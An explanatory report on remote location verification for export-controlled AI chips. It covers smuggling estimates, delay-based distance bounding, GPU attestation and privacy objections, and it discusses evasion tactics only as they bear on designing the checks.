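# Verifying the location of AI chips: methods, privacy and sovereignty objections, and proofs without disclosure

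## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

Location verification means checking, after AI chips are sold, that they are still in the country or building specified by an export licence or contract. The United States has taken the most interest in it. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and US law bars the most powerful ones from China, but many have reached China anyway. Verification methods range from inspector visits to timed signals sent over the internet. Chipmakers and foreign governments have objected to the remote methods, asking what else the checks reveal and to whom.

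An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The chips in dispute are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia: the A100, H100 and H200, and the newer B200 and B300 of its Blackwell generation. They sit in servers, and a large data centre holds thousands of servers. The operator is the company that runs the data centre. A tenant is a customer who rents computing from the operator, and may live on another continent and never touch the hardware. A neocloud is an operator whose main business is renting out AI chips.

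The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, first restricted advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the core rules generally restrict exports of advanced chips to China, Hong Kong and Macau, and to companies headquartered there, wherever those companies take delivery. Which chips they cover has changed several times. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in December 2026 the H200 was the most advanced chip Nvidia could ship to China under licence, and that the company had stopped selling even that.

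### How chips leave the legal route

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Many others go first to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then to one of a few large distributors, then to one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains who is legally responsible at each step. A foreign reseller who passes a chip to a forbidden buyer breaks US law, because the export controls apply to the chip wherever it goes. Nvidia and the server builders, however, are not responsible for a later resale unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs in a transaction, but they may see none in a sale three steps down the chain.

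Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote that paper and is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. BIS had no specific licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until its rule of November 2026, so for years the first shipment could be lawful.

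In the largest criminal case so far, US prosecutors allege that several Super Micro employees sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for traces in public records instead. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, its report of that September, describes three pathways:

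- **Purchases by universities and research institutes.** Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, bundled inside larger contracts and supplied through uncredentialed companies.
- **Transit through other Asian countries.** Trade records for 2023 to 2025 show 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.
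- **Opaque ownership.** Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

The first two add up to about $15 million, far less than the Super Micro case. They are good evidence of routes but poor evidence of scale, because the count includes only chips named in a public document. The third is a reason for suspicion, not an observed diversion.

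### How many chips

Tavenner (2026) gives a much larger number in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. By one estimate, which Tavenner does not name, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Two published figures fit, and both appear in a comparison by the research group Epoch AI. To read them one needs a unit, the H100-equivalent, which converts chips of different models into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. (It is a rough unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, scores low on it and yet is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.) These are the medians, with 90% ranges:

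| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's 466,000 is the likelier source of the figure, because CSET's sentence is about chips and Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher who gave the interview, mentions Epoch AI's model but not ChinaTalk's. Either way, the figure is the middle of a range from roughly 200,000 to over a million.

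The estimates in the three rows are not independent. The earliest comes from a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), by Grunewald and Tim Fist. Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers declared implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS estimate forward into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

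Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most careful attempt so far to estimate how many chips have been diverted, and it works from two sides. On the export side, Epoch AI added up every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and journalism, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, and raised it to account for schemes that nobody has caught. The upward adjustment matters most. Epoch AI guessed that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median estimate from the export side was 530,000.

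On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000. It combined the two estimates into a headline figure of 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

This estimate is uncertain. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of the export-side list, and no court has ruled on either allegation. The Megaspeed entry is based on the difference between the 136,000 or more GPUs that the company imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The detection rate is a guess informed by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

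Customs data provide a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This mismatch is roughly what one would expect if billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China through Malaysia, though it does not show what was inside the servers.

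### Nvidia's view

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. Part of the reasoning, as reported in Droulers (2025), *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, was that the hardware is too large to smuggle easily. In the summer of 2026 a spokesperson was still telling Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a nonstarter" (*Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

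That position has since changed. On 3 December 2026 Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed.

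ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a Hebrew-language report from November 2026, says that Nvidia considers smuggling negligible compared with China's own capacity to make chips. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. Publicly alleged smuggling alone amounts to about a quarter of everything China bought legally or made domestically through the end of 2025, and the ratio to domestic production alone must be higher. Nvidia would be right only if most of the allegations were false or Chinese production grew enormously in 2026.

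### What paper records miss

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary confessions and visits to buyers abroad. These methods work to a degree, as the indictments show, but they mostly provide information about the moment of sale. Avellar and Grunewald note that export filings let BIS add up what a company has received over the years, but not what it has in its racks today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. Only a special class of pre-approved data centres has to keep one and report on it twice a year.

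Smugglers also forge documents and hide behind layers of companies, and in the Super Micro case the defendants allegedly disguised dummy servers as real ones for the inspectors. Inspections also take a lot of labour, and BIS has little to spare. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, to police all exports with both civilian and military uses. The goods in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than five times that. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

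A remote check is appealing because its evidence comes from the hardware, not the owner's paperwork. It relies on attestation and a landmark server. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key held in its hardware to sign a statement of which chip it is and what firmware (built-in control software) it runs. A landmark server is a trusted server at a known place that sends timed challenges to chips. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply rules out a distant chip.

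Both differ from telemetry, which often comes up in the same arguments. Telemetry means measurements that a machine automatically sends to a remote server, such as temperature, power draw or memory use. A timed location check can work without telemetry.

Feldgoise argues that remote checks would give BIS leads by flagging chips that are out of place, and would make smugglers spend money on evasion. Serious proponents do not expect the checks to stop smuggling. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check, to the annual defence bill.

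### Where, who and what

Knowing where a chip is does not by itself establish who is using it or for what. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish three questions: whether the chip is still in its authorised place, whether the people who acquire or use it are legitimate, and whether they use it for something forbidden. Public debate tends to treat these as one question, but a good answer to one may be no help in answering the others.

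Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a GPU in a Singapore server that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would return the same result in both cases. The article treats this as a reason to reject tracking, but the example seems to show only that location checks can't identify who is using a chip or for what, which they were never designed to do. They would still detect a server that leaves Singapore.

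Chinese companies have rented a great deal of computing from data centres abroad, which was generally legal until the BIS rule of November 2026 set limits on it. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two fifths of China's AI computing power. The smuggling estimates above exclude these chips because they stayed in the data centres abroad, where every one of them could pass a daily location check.

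Each question also requires different information. To check location, a verifier needs to know which chip replied and roughly how far away it is. To identify the user, it needs the names of customers and their owners. To check use, it needs some view of the work itself, or at least of how much computing each tenant received. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location checks as not invasive, and audits of the capacity cloud companies provide to customers as relatively invasive. They also list a less invasive way to check use, comparing a buyer's declared purpose with its public line of business, but rate its effectiveness as low.

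### Some disclosure is unavoidable

A verifier must learn at least whether a chip is in a permitted location to tell an honest operator from a smuggler. Real systems disclose more than that, and people disagree about how much more they should disclose, who should receive the information and what recipients may do with it.

Export controls on chips are mostly about countries, so a check that identifies the building gives the verifier more information than the rule requires, and one that also reports power draw gives even more. Engineers and privacy lawyers use the term "data minimisation" for the opposite practice of collecting only the data that a stated purpose needs.

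The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, answers the charge of surveillance by pointing out that companies, not government agencies, would hold the location data. It says the companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and the government would have no live feed. These terms do limit the government's access, but they may reassure an operator in Texas more than one in Kuala Lumpur, for whom the company holding the data is foreign and subject to US law.

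## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

How much a remote check discloses depends on how it works. The leading candidate is delay-based (or ping-based) location verification, in which a landmark server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Engineers developed most of these schemes to catch cloud storage companies that saved money by moving customers' files abroad in breach of contract. Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and several later proposals build on theirs.

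### A single measurement

The landmark generates a random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the chip. The chip computes a reply from the challenge and its secret key, then sends the reply back. The landmark uses its own clock to measure the round-trip time, from when the challenge leaves to when the reply arrives. It then checks that only this chip could have produced the reply.

The challenge must be fresh and random. A smuggler who could predict it could have the chip prepare replies in advance, then use an ordinary computer near the landmark to send them immediately while the chip was in another country. The reply must also depend on the chip's key, because otherwise that computer could answer without the chip. The landmark measures the delay because the chip's owner might tamper with any clock on the premises.

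Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical note with the same title as the IAPS paper, the server's CPU would handle the connection and pass along messages signed by the AI chip. Each landmark would repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and keep only the shortest time. Network problems such as congestion and detours only add delay, so the shortest time is the least affected by them.

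### From milliseconds to kilometres

The round-trip time covers the outward journey, the chip's processing and the journey back. Subtract the processing, halve the rest, and multiply by the speed of the signal:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre, or 200 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 150 km.

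Suppose an operator reports that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after querying it. Even if none of that time went to processing, the chip is within 200 km at fibre speed and within 300 km at vacuum speed. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is about 2,000 km away. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back in a vacuum, and 20 in fibre, so the chip is not in Hainan. It could still be outside Singapore, because a chip across the strait in Malaysia, or on Sumatra, could reply just as fast.

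A slow reply establishes much less. IAPS found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An operator can also add delay on purpose. Timing can therefore rule out a forbidden location, but it can't prove that a chip is in one. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. Operators would then gain nothing by adding delay, but honest operators with bad connections would come under suspicion.

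The same reasoning rules out the most obvious trick, putting a relay in Singapore that forwards the challenge to a chip in Hainan. The reply still has to travel the whole distance, so the relay only makes the chip look further away. A relay would work if the smuggler could copy the chip's key onto it, so the method depends on the hardware keeping the key secure.

### Keeping the signature off the clock

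The Singapore example assumed that the chip answers almost instantly. But signing takes time, and the landmark cannot measure how much. Suppose the chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign each challenge before replying. The honest chip in Singapore now answers after 22 milliseconds instead of 2. If all of that is counted as travel time, the chip could be up to 2,200 km away in fibre or 3,300 km in a vacuum, which puts Hainan back inside the circle.

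A verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature, and that is hard to establish for hardware in somebody else's building. If the verifier subtracted the full 20 milliseconds for signing, a smuggler could hide a chip's distance by signing faster. A chip in Hainan on a direct fibre line would spend 20 milliseconds on the journey, and if it signed in 2, its reply would also arrive after 22, so the landmark would measure the same delay in both cases.

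Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution in 1993 under the name of distance-bounding protocols. They moved the slow cryptography out of the timed step. Applied to a chip and a landmark, their protocol runs as follows:

1. The chip picks a string of random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to them, meaning a short cryptographic value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The landmark starts its clock and sends random bits of its own. The chip compares each one with its own bit in the same position and answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The landmark stops the clock.
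3. The chip reveals its original bits and signs a record of the exchange. The landmark checks that the bits fit the commitment and that the replies follow from them.

The comparison in the second step takes nanoseconds because it is one of the simplest operations a circuit can perform. The signature in the third step can take 20 milliseconds or 20 seconds without changing the measured distance.

A distant chip can appear close only by sending its answers before the challenge reaches it. It must guess each bit with an even chance of being right, so its chance of getting 30 bits right is about one in a billion. Brands and Chaum sent the bits one at a time, which suits short ranges, where nanoseconds matter. Measurements over the internet don't need that precision, so a single message could carry a 128-bit challenge.

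This method works only if the timed reply depends on a secret held only in the AI chip, so the random bits must stay inside the chip until timing ends. If the owner can read them earlier, a computer in Singapore can send the quick replies while a chip in Hainan does the signing. A system has the same weakness if it checks the chip's signature first and then times ordinary pings, which any machine at the address can answer.

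### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's bound defines a disc on the map, centred on the landmark. The chip must be in the area where all the discs overlap, so more landmarks usually mean a smaller region. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore. If landmarks in both cities received replies after 2 milliseconds, the fibre-speed discs would each have a radius of 200 km and would overlap in a lens about 100 km wide and 265 km long. Neither city lies in the lens, so a declaration that the chip was in Singapore would be inconsistent with the measurements.

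In practice the discs are often far too big, because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance was 7,500 km. Many systems therefore calibrate by having the landmarks, whose positions are known, ping one another to measure how far a signal normally gets in a given time. The unsigned note recommends plotting these distances against time and drawing a curve that about 95% of them fall below. O'Gara and colleagues list more elaborate methods, including probability maps built from each landmark's past measurements.

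Calibration makes location estimates more precise but less certain. Even when no one is cheating, about one observation in twenty falls outside a 95% curve. An adversary can also exploit the gap between how fast signals usually travel and how fast they could travel by leasing dark fibre, which is cable already in the ground that is available for private use. Signals on it avoid the detours and queues of the public internet, so a chip at the end of the line looks closer than it is. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. By its estimate, a line covering the hundred kilometres or so from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a company hiding a few thousand smuggled chips could afford.

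Dark fibre does not beat the uncalibrated bound, however, because the signal still travels through glass and the round trip from Singapore to Hainan still takes 20 milliseconds. To do better, a smuggler would need radio or laser links, whose signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier can counter this by using vacuum speed in its own calculation, but many honest chips would then fail. IAPS tried this with real ping times and concluded that honest chips might fail more than half the time.

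An example in the IAPS paper shows how easily a chip outside China can fail a test meant to confirm that it isn't there. A signal between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At fibre speed, this puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and no part of China is that close. At vacuum speed, the limit rises to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test can't rule it out and the chip fails. For a chip that really is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, and the chip fails at either speed. A landmark in Tokyo would let the Tokyo chip pass, and most difficulties with timing get smaller as landmarks get closer.

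Landmarks can also report false measurements if someone breaks into them or bribes their operators. IAPS cites an experiment in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024) presents a protocol designed to resist such attacks. It adds signatures to ordinary pings and combines the results in a way that tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants. Sheng and colleagues were originally concerned with blockchains that pay people to run machines in particular places, which gives everyone a reason to cheat.

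### How accurate it is

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, gives a median accuracy of "about 60 miles" in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) but does not name a study. The figure probably comes from a 2022 paper by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, since the unsigned note attributes a median error below 100 km to that paper, and 60 miles is just under 100 km.

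Kohls and Diaz studied decentralised computer networks, not AI chips. Their result comes from Europe, where they used 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. According to the note, Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open research question how accurate the method can be in and around export-controlled countries, which is where accuracy matters.

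FAI adds that 60 miles is precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy", but this doesn't follow from a median error. Half of the errors are larger than the median, and an enforcement agency needs to know how much larger. Their size could decide the case for a data centre in Gdansk, which is near the Russian border, but would make no difference for one in the middle of Australia.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to check rented chips that offer no built-in attestation, and tests it on real GPUs. Using 167 public landmarks, the method placed a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all eleven decoys. It located a B200 more precisely, to within 44 km, because the landmarks around it were denser. Two chips are a small sample, but the difference between them suggests that no single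 accuracy figure applies worldwide.

A median error describes how far a best guess typically is from the truth, whereas the Singapore calculation gave a maximum distance for the chip. Export controls mostly need a maximum, and a bound of 1,000 km may be adequate if the nearest forbidden territory is 2,000 km away.

### The H100 demonstration, landmarks and cost

By July 2025 a small team of data-centre security specialists had run ping-based location on an Nvidia H100. According to FAI, they built the prototype in a few weeks, using only publicly available software and running it within the chip's existing confidential-computing features. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. The prototype shows that a chip already on the market can take part in the exchange without new hardware. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the system is or how well it would resist an owner trying to defeat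 it, and FAI reports no measured error. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing a location feature on the same principle.

Estimates of how many landmarks the world needs differ because they are for different tasks. IAPS considers only the task of showing that chips are outside restricted countries, and concludes that several dozen landmarks would probably be enough. A few could serve each of the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia, while East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. The experiments that reached an accuracy of 100 km used 80 and 450 landmarks for a single region.

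IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It tentatively estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty landmarks would cost at most $150,000 to install and $325,000 a year to run, so the estimate of less than $1 million is plausible.

Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is much higher. They put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose paper contains no yearly sum of that size. At the IAPS prices, even $2.5 million would pay for more than 380 servers. The higher estimate may therefore describe a denser network, closer to the American experiment than to the several dozen landmarks that IAPS had in mind, though Avellar and Grunewald don't explain it. The disagreement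 has little bearing on whether to build the system, because even the top of the range is half a percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

The traffic should not be a problem either, although O'Gara and colleagues ask how such protocols would scale to millions of chips. If ten landmarks each pinged the same million chips 20 times a day, the whole network would handle about 2,300 pings a second. Investigating the failures would take far more work than sending the pings.

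*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ping-based verification, which relies on signal timing, with other ways of locating chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, GPS and lookups based on a chip's network connections all fell short on security.

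They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to see which of the two surviving methods found more diverted chips for the money. Inspections did not beat timing in any of them. This is strong evidence about value for money, but it does not show what share of smuggled chips timing would catch. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that timing has serious limitations. CSET concludes that the best arrangement would probably combine a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

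### Why not GPS or an address lookup?

GPS is far more precise than timing and, under good conditions, can locate a receiver to within about three metres. But a chip would need an antenna and a clear view of the satellites, and data centres are full of metal and radio interference. A larger problem is spoofing, because civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and anyone with a transmitter can imitate them. IAPS mentions researchers who built a working spoofing device for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. A GPS receiver also calculates its own position, and here the person under suspicion has control of the receiver.

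An IP address lookup takes even less effort. Every machine on the internet has a numerical address, and databases match blocks of addresses to places. The lookup shows where the machine's traffic joins the public network, which may be far from the machine itself.

In a case from October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at Chinese IP addresses. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the firm cautioned that a proxy or VPN could carry traffic through China while the hardware sat elsewhere. A smuggler could use the same method to give a chip in Shenzhen a Malaysian IP address, and a lookup would then place it in Malaysia.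 If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sent the chip a timed challenge, the reply would at least arrive too slowly to confirm that the chip was nearby.

### Chips that timing cannot check

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore can't locate chips between export and installation, including during shipping and storage. This gap matters because smuggled chips typically pass through a relabelling warehouse.

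The gap remains after the chip reaches China, because its new owner doesn't have to connect it to a landmark. The owner can block the messages and use the chip as normal. The verifier then gets no response, but it would also get none from a chip in a Malaysian storeroom. A missing response is informative only if someone keeps a list of which chips exist and where they should be, and requires each chip to respond by a certain date. Under the unsigned note's proposal, owners would report when they resell or retire a chip, so that an unexplained absence stands out.

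Some legitimate chips will also never respond because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, some data centres deliberately keep their machines off the internet for security. Connecting those machines to the landmarks would weaken a protection that the same governments often encourage.

Avellar and Grunewald describe one check that works on an unplugged chip. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an authorised site, such as a nearby US embassy. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, but concede that staff would have to watch for swapped serial numbers and replicas. CSET, however, judges mail-in inspections to be insecure.

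It is also hard to tell from signal delay which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A hundred kilometres of fibre adds one millisecond to the round-trip time, and an ordinary detour on the internet adds more. A chip in Kaliningrad that is supposed to be in Gdansk could pass with only a little help. The unsigned note also lists the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas as places that need a particularly dense network of landmarks. Satellites might help at such sites. O'Gara and colleagues mention the authenticated signals of Galileo, the European counterpart to GPS, which are harder to fake, but the operator would have to install an antenna.

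Rented chips stay out of reach too, because they never leave the permitted country.

### The least data that would do

To check a rule about countries by timing, the verifier needs to know only which chip replied, on what date, and whether the reply arrived in time. In the Singapore example, the cut-off could be 13 milliseconds. A landmark could compare the measured time with the cut-off, record only a pass or fail, and immediately discard the time.

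Real designs would reveal somewhat more. A chip that connects to a landmark shows it an IP address, and in the unsigned note's design, the first landmark passes that address to the others. Stored round-trip times are more sensitive than a pass or fail, because a sudden change can show that a chip has moved, even when both sites are legal. IAPS lists this as a benefit for regulators, though an operator might not see it as one.

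A denser network of landmarks could also reduce privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure add-on hardware, describes timing by a landmark as relatively private because it is normally so imprecise, but notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it with high precision. Adding landmarks to reduce false alarms and settle border cases would therefore also bring the system closer to identifying the chip's building.

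The proposal includes an option that avoids this by reversing the roles. The device sends challenges to the landmarks and times their replies, potentially without identifying itself. It calculates its own position and signs a statement that it is in an allowed area, without saying where. The verifier would learn almost nothing else, but would have to trust the clock and calculations of a machine in the operator's possession.

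## Proving a chip's identity, and the security objection

Timing a reply shows only that something near the landmark answered. An ordinary server could answer in place of a GPU that a smuggler has moved, so a location check also needs proof that the reply came from one particular chip. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already provide such proof, though Nvidia built the feature for another purpose.

### How attestation works

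Customers who rent GPUs for sensitive work want to know, before they upload anything, that the machine at the other end is a genuine GPU running genuine firmware. Attestation lets them check. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe what happens on the chip, and Intel (2026) documents the checks that follow. The whole procedure runs like this:

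1. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. Anyone can check the GPU's signatures with the public key, but only the secret key can make them.
2. When the GPU starts up, it loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also records measurements of its firmware, which are short digests that change if anyone alters the code.
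3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. Driver software on the same server passes the report and the certificates to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to Nvidia. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
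5. The verifier issues a signed verdict, which the customer can show to others.

Nvidia's own cloud service usually acts as the verifier. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe how it fetches the reference values, queries the revocation service and signs the result.

Intel publishes a sample verdict for two Blackwell GPUs. It lists each GPU's model, 48-digit unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, nonce and certificate status. No field records where the GPU is, so the location still has to come from the timing.

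In the sample, the GPU's own certificate expires on the last day of 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027. In practice, a GPU's identity never expires, so if someone copies its key, the copy works until Nvidia finds out and revokes the certificate.

A GPU that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. Nvidia has a repair procedure for some Hopper chips that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the measurements, and Nvidia warned that this could cause attestation to fail with certain driver versions. BIS would have to distinguish repairs from tampering before treating a failure as evidence.

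### What Nvidia learns from each request

According to the privacy notice for Nvidia's attestation service, the company collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and certificates. Nvidia uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it is no longer needed for these purposes. The notice sets no time limit. So from each request Nvidia can learn which GPU someone is checking, which firmware and driver it has, and when and from what network address the request came. The attestation report contains nothing about the customer's data or the GPU's work.

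NVIDIA's (2025) terms for a free research version are almost the same, except that they list the device's identity "key pair" among the data collected. A key pair includes the private key, and anyone who had that could impersonate the GPU. This is probably just imprecise wording, since Nvidia's documentation for its switch systems states that only the device has access to its private key.

A customer who attests once before uploading a model discloses little. But a location scheme that made the same request every day would give Nvidia a dated list of network addresses for every chip, and Nvidia could look up approximate locations for many of those addresses.

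An operator could disclose less by checking the report locally. Intel offers this option, but its local verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A status query normally identifies the certificate, so Nvidia might still learn which chip was being checked, though it would no longer receive the report. Cryptographers have also developed anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

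### Why landmarks can't manage without a secret

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no arrangement of landmarks removes the need for the key. If a machine's position is its only credential, no timing protocol can stop cheats who work together.

The proof is an attack, which is easiest to follow with two landmarks. Suppose the landmarks are 1,200 km apart with a data centre halfway between them, signals travel 300 km per millisecond, and computing a reply takes no time. Both landmarks send a challenge at the same moment. An honest machine in the data centre receives both challenges 2 milliseconds later, and its replies reach the landmarks 4 milliseconds after the challenges were sent.

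Now suppose the data centre is empty. Two accomplices wait 300 km from it, one in the direction of each landmark. Each intercepts the nearer landmark's challenge at 1 millisecond and forwards it to the other, 600 km away, where it arrives at 3 milliseconds. Both accomplices now have both challenges and work out what the honest machine would have replied. Each sends the reply to the nearer landmark, 300 km away, where it arrives at 4 milliseconds, exactly when an honest reply would have.

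The same trick works with any number of landmarks. The cheats put an accomplice on the line between each landmark and the claimed position, all at the same distance from that position. Each accomplice forwards every message to the others and holds back its own copy until they all have one. The accomplices then have all the information that an honest machine at the claimed position would have had. They get it slightly later, but they are closer to the landmarks by just enough to make up for the delay. Each extra landmark requires at most one extra accomplice. Making the replies depend on hard mathematical problems doesn't help, because the accomplices only have to solve problems that the honest machine could also solve.

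Chandran and colleagues did find a solution, but it requires a limit on how much data the cheats can store. One landmark broadcasts a random stream too large for anyone to store, and another sends a short key, timed so that the two meet at the claimed position. The correct reply depends on both, so only a machine at that position can compute it in time. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) calls this kind of setting "relatively hard to justify in practice". *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original protocols needed another assumption besides limited memory.

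The 2009 paper briefly mentions a more practical solution, in which the verifiers give every prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, with a secret inside. Chandran and colleagues set this aside because they wanted position to be the only credential, but such hardware is roughly what an AI chip with its own key is supposed to be. An accomplice near a landmark can't compute the reply without the key, so the attack fails because the challenge has to travel to the real chip and back, and that chip can be in only one place.

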